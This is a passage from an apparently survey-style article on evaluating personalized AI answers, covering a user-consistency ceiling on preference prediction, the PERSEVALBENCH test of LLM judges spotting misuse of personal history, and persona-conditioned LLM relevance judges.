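People's inconsistency limits how accurately any method can predict their verdicts, and the memory study also allows an estimate of that limit. Three days after the experiment, ten participants judged some of their pairs again. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%.

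Let *p* be the chance that a verdict matches the person's stable preference. If *p* is the same for every verdict and the two verdicts are independent, they agree when both match the preference or both depart from it:

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.68

The solution is *p* = 0.80. Under these assumptions, no predictor can be expected to match more than 80% of users' verdicts, even if it knows every stable preference. Dong and colleagues thought the limit for real people was probably higher, at 90%.

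The estimate is rough, because with 75 comparisons, sampling error alone could put the ceiling between about 69% and 88%, and having only ten people adds to the uncertainty. The ceiling is also lower if some preferences are firmer than others. For example, if people had a settled preference in 36% of comparisons and chose at random in the rest, they would still repeat their first verdict 68% of the time, but the best predictor would be right only 68% of the time. The ceiling is lower still if people remembered their first verdicts and repeated them.

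When the first verdict was "much better", agreement was 73.9%, and the same formula gives a ceiling of 85%. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes its model's 72.8% as approaching the 73.9%. But inconsistency in either verdict lowers the 73.9%, while a model has to match only one verdict, so the model may have considerably more room to improve.

### Whether LLM judges can spot misuse of personal information

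An LLM judge that cannot predict a user's choice might still recognise obvious mistakes. Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PERSEVALBENCH* with 403 invented conversations. Each has one answer that uses the user's history properly and another with a deliberate error. In one, a user who wanted only online options later says a mix of online and in-person is fine, but the faulty answer still follows the earlier preference. The judge is given one answer at a time and must label its use of the history as proper, too little or too much.

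| Judge | Errors recognised | Good answers wrongly faulted |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 66.5% | 24.6% |
| GLM-5 | 64.3% | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 62.5% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.0% | 2.5% |
| Always answering "too much" | 67.7% | 100% |

The last row shows why a test needs both columns. An error that overuses one fact and underuses another counts as recognised under either label, which raises the score of a judge that always gives the same label.

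In a sample of 100 conversations, two people each recognised 94% of the answers that used too little of the history, compared with 64% for the best LLM. The LLMs often detected a problem but misidentified it, labelling 27% of these answers as using too much of the history. A developer who relied on these judgements might remove personal information from an assistant that needed to use more of it. Highlighting the relevant parts of the conversation barely improved the LLMs' judgements.

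People did worse on answers that personalized too much. They recognised 56% of them on average, against 70% for Kimi K2.5, which also raised far more false alarms. The benchmark's design determined the correct label, so people may have missed some of these answers because they found the extra personalization harmless. The conversations have no real users who could settle the question.

The LLMs did much better when they saw both answers side by side, picking the better one 89% of the time. In the memory study, GPT-5.2 also saw both answers but was right only 58% of the time. The models and materials differ, but the contrast suggests that following a designer's rules about personal information is easier than predicting what the user will prefer.

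### LLM judges with personas

Some researchers give an LLM judge a persona, a short description of someone whose role it should play. In *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*, Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) added personas to the UMBRELA prompt and tested six LLMs on two TREC collections. For a query about whether teachers should notify parents of state testing, the personas included a single parent campaigning for education reform, a sociology professor and, as a deliberate mismatch, a nightclub interior designer.

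Most judgements stayed close to those made without a persona. Personas mainly made the judges stricter or more lenient, and did not consistently bring their judgements closer to the human labels. With GPT-4o, every persona lowered average agreement on both collections. With Qwen2.5-72B, a mismatched persona raised agreement on 74% of the queries in one collection, more than any of the matched personas did. The improvement therefore can't depend on the persona sharing the searcher's point of view.

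Personality prompts give a similar result. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* told five LLMs to act as people with high or low levels of five traits. Low agreeableness, which the prompt described as sceptical and blunt, most consistently improved agreement with the shared standard labels. With DeepSeek-V3, kappa rose from 0.275 to 0.308 on one collection. LLM judges tend to be too lenient, so a sceptical persona may help just by making them stricter. The study did not check whether disagreeable people would give the same grades.

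A persona can stand in for a set of instructions, such as "penalise claims without evidence", because anyone can check whether the judge followed them. Changing the persona can also show which results depend on the judge's outlook. Mohtadi and colleagues found that changing it moved search systems about two places in the ranking on average, but one moved by 32. A developer could ask real users to judge the documents that caused such changes.

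A persona can't stand in for a particular user without evidence from that user. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which persona details explained only a small part of the variation in people's labels, and they warn that simulated annotators can amplify stereotypes. Two single parents who campaign for education reform may want different articles about school testing. To show that a persona represents one of them, a developer would have to collect that parent's judgements and check that the persona predicts them better than the other parent's persona does.
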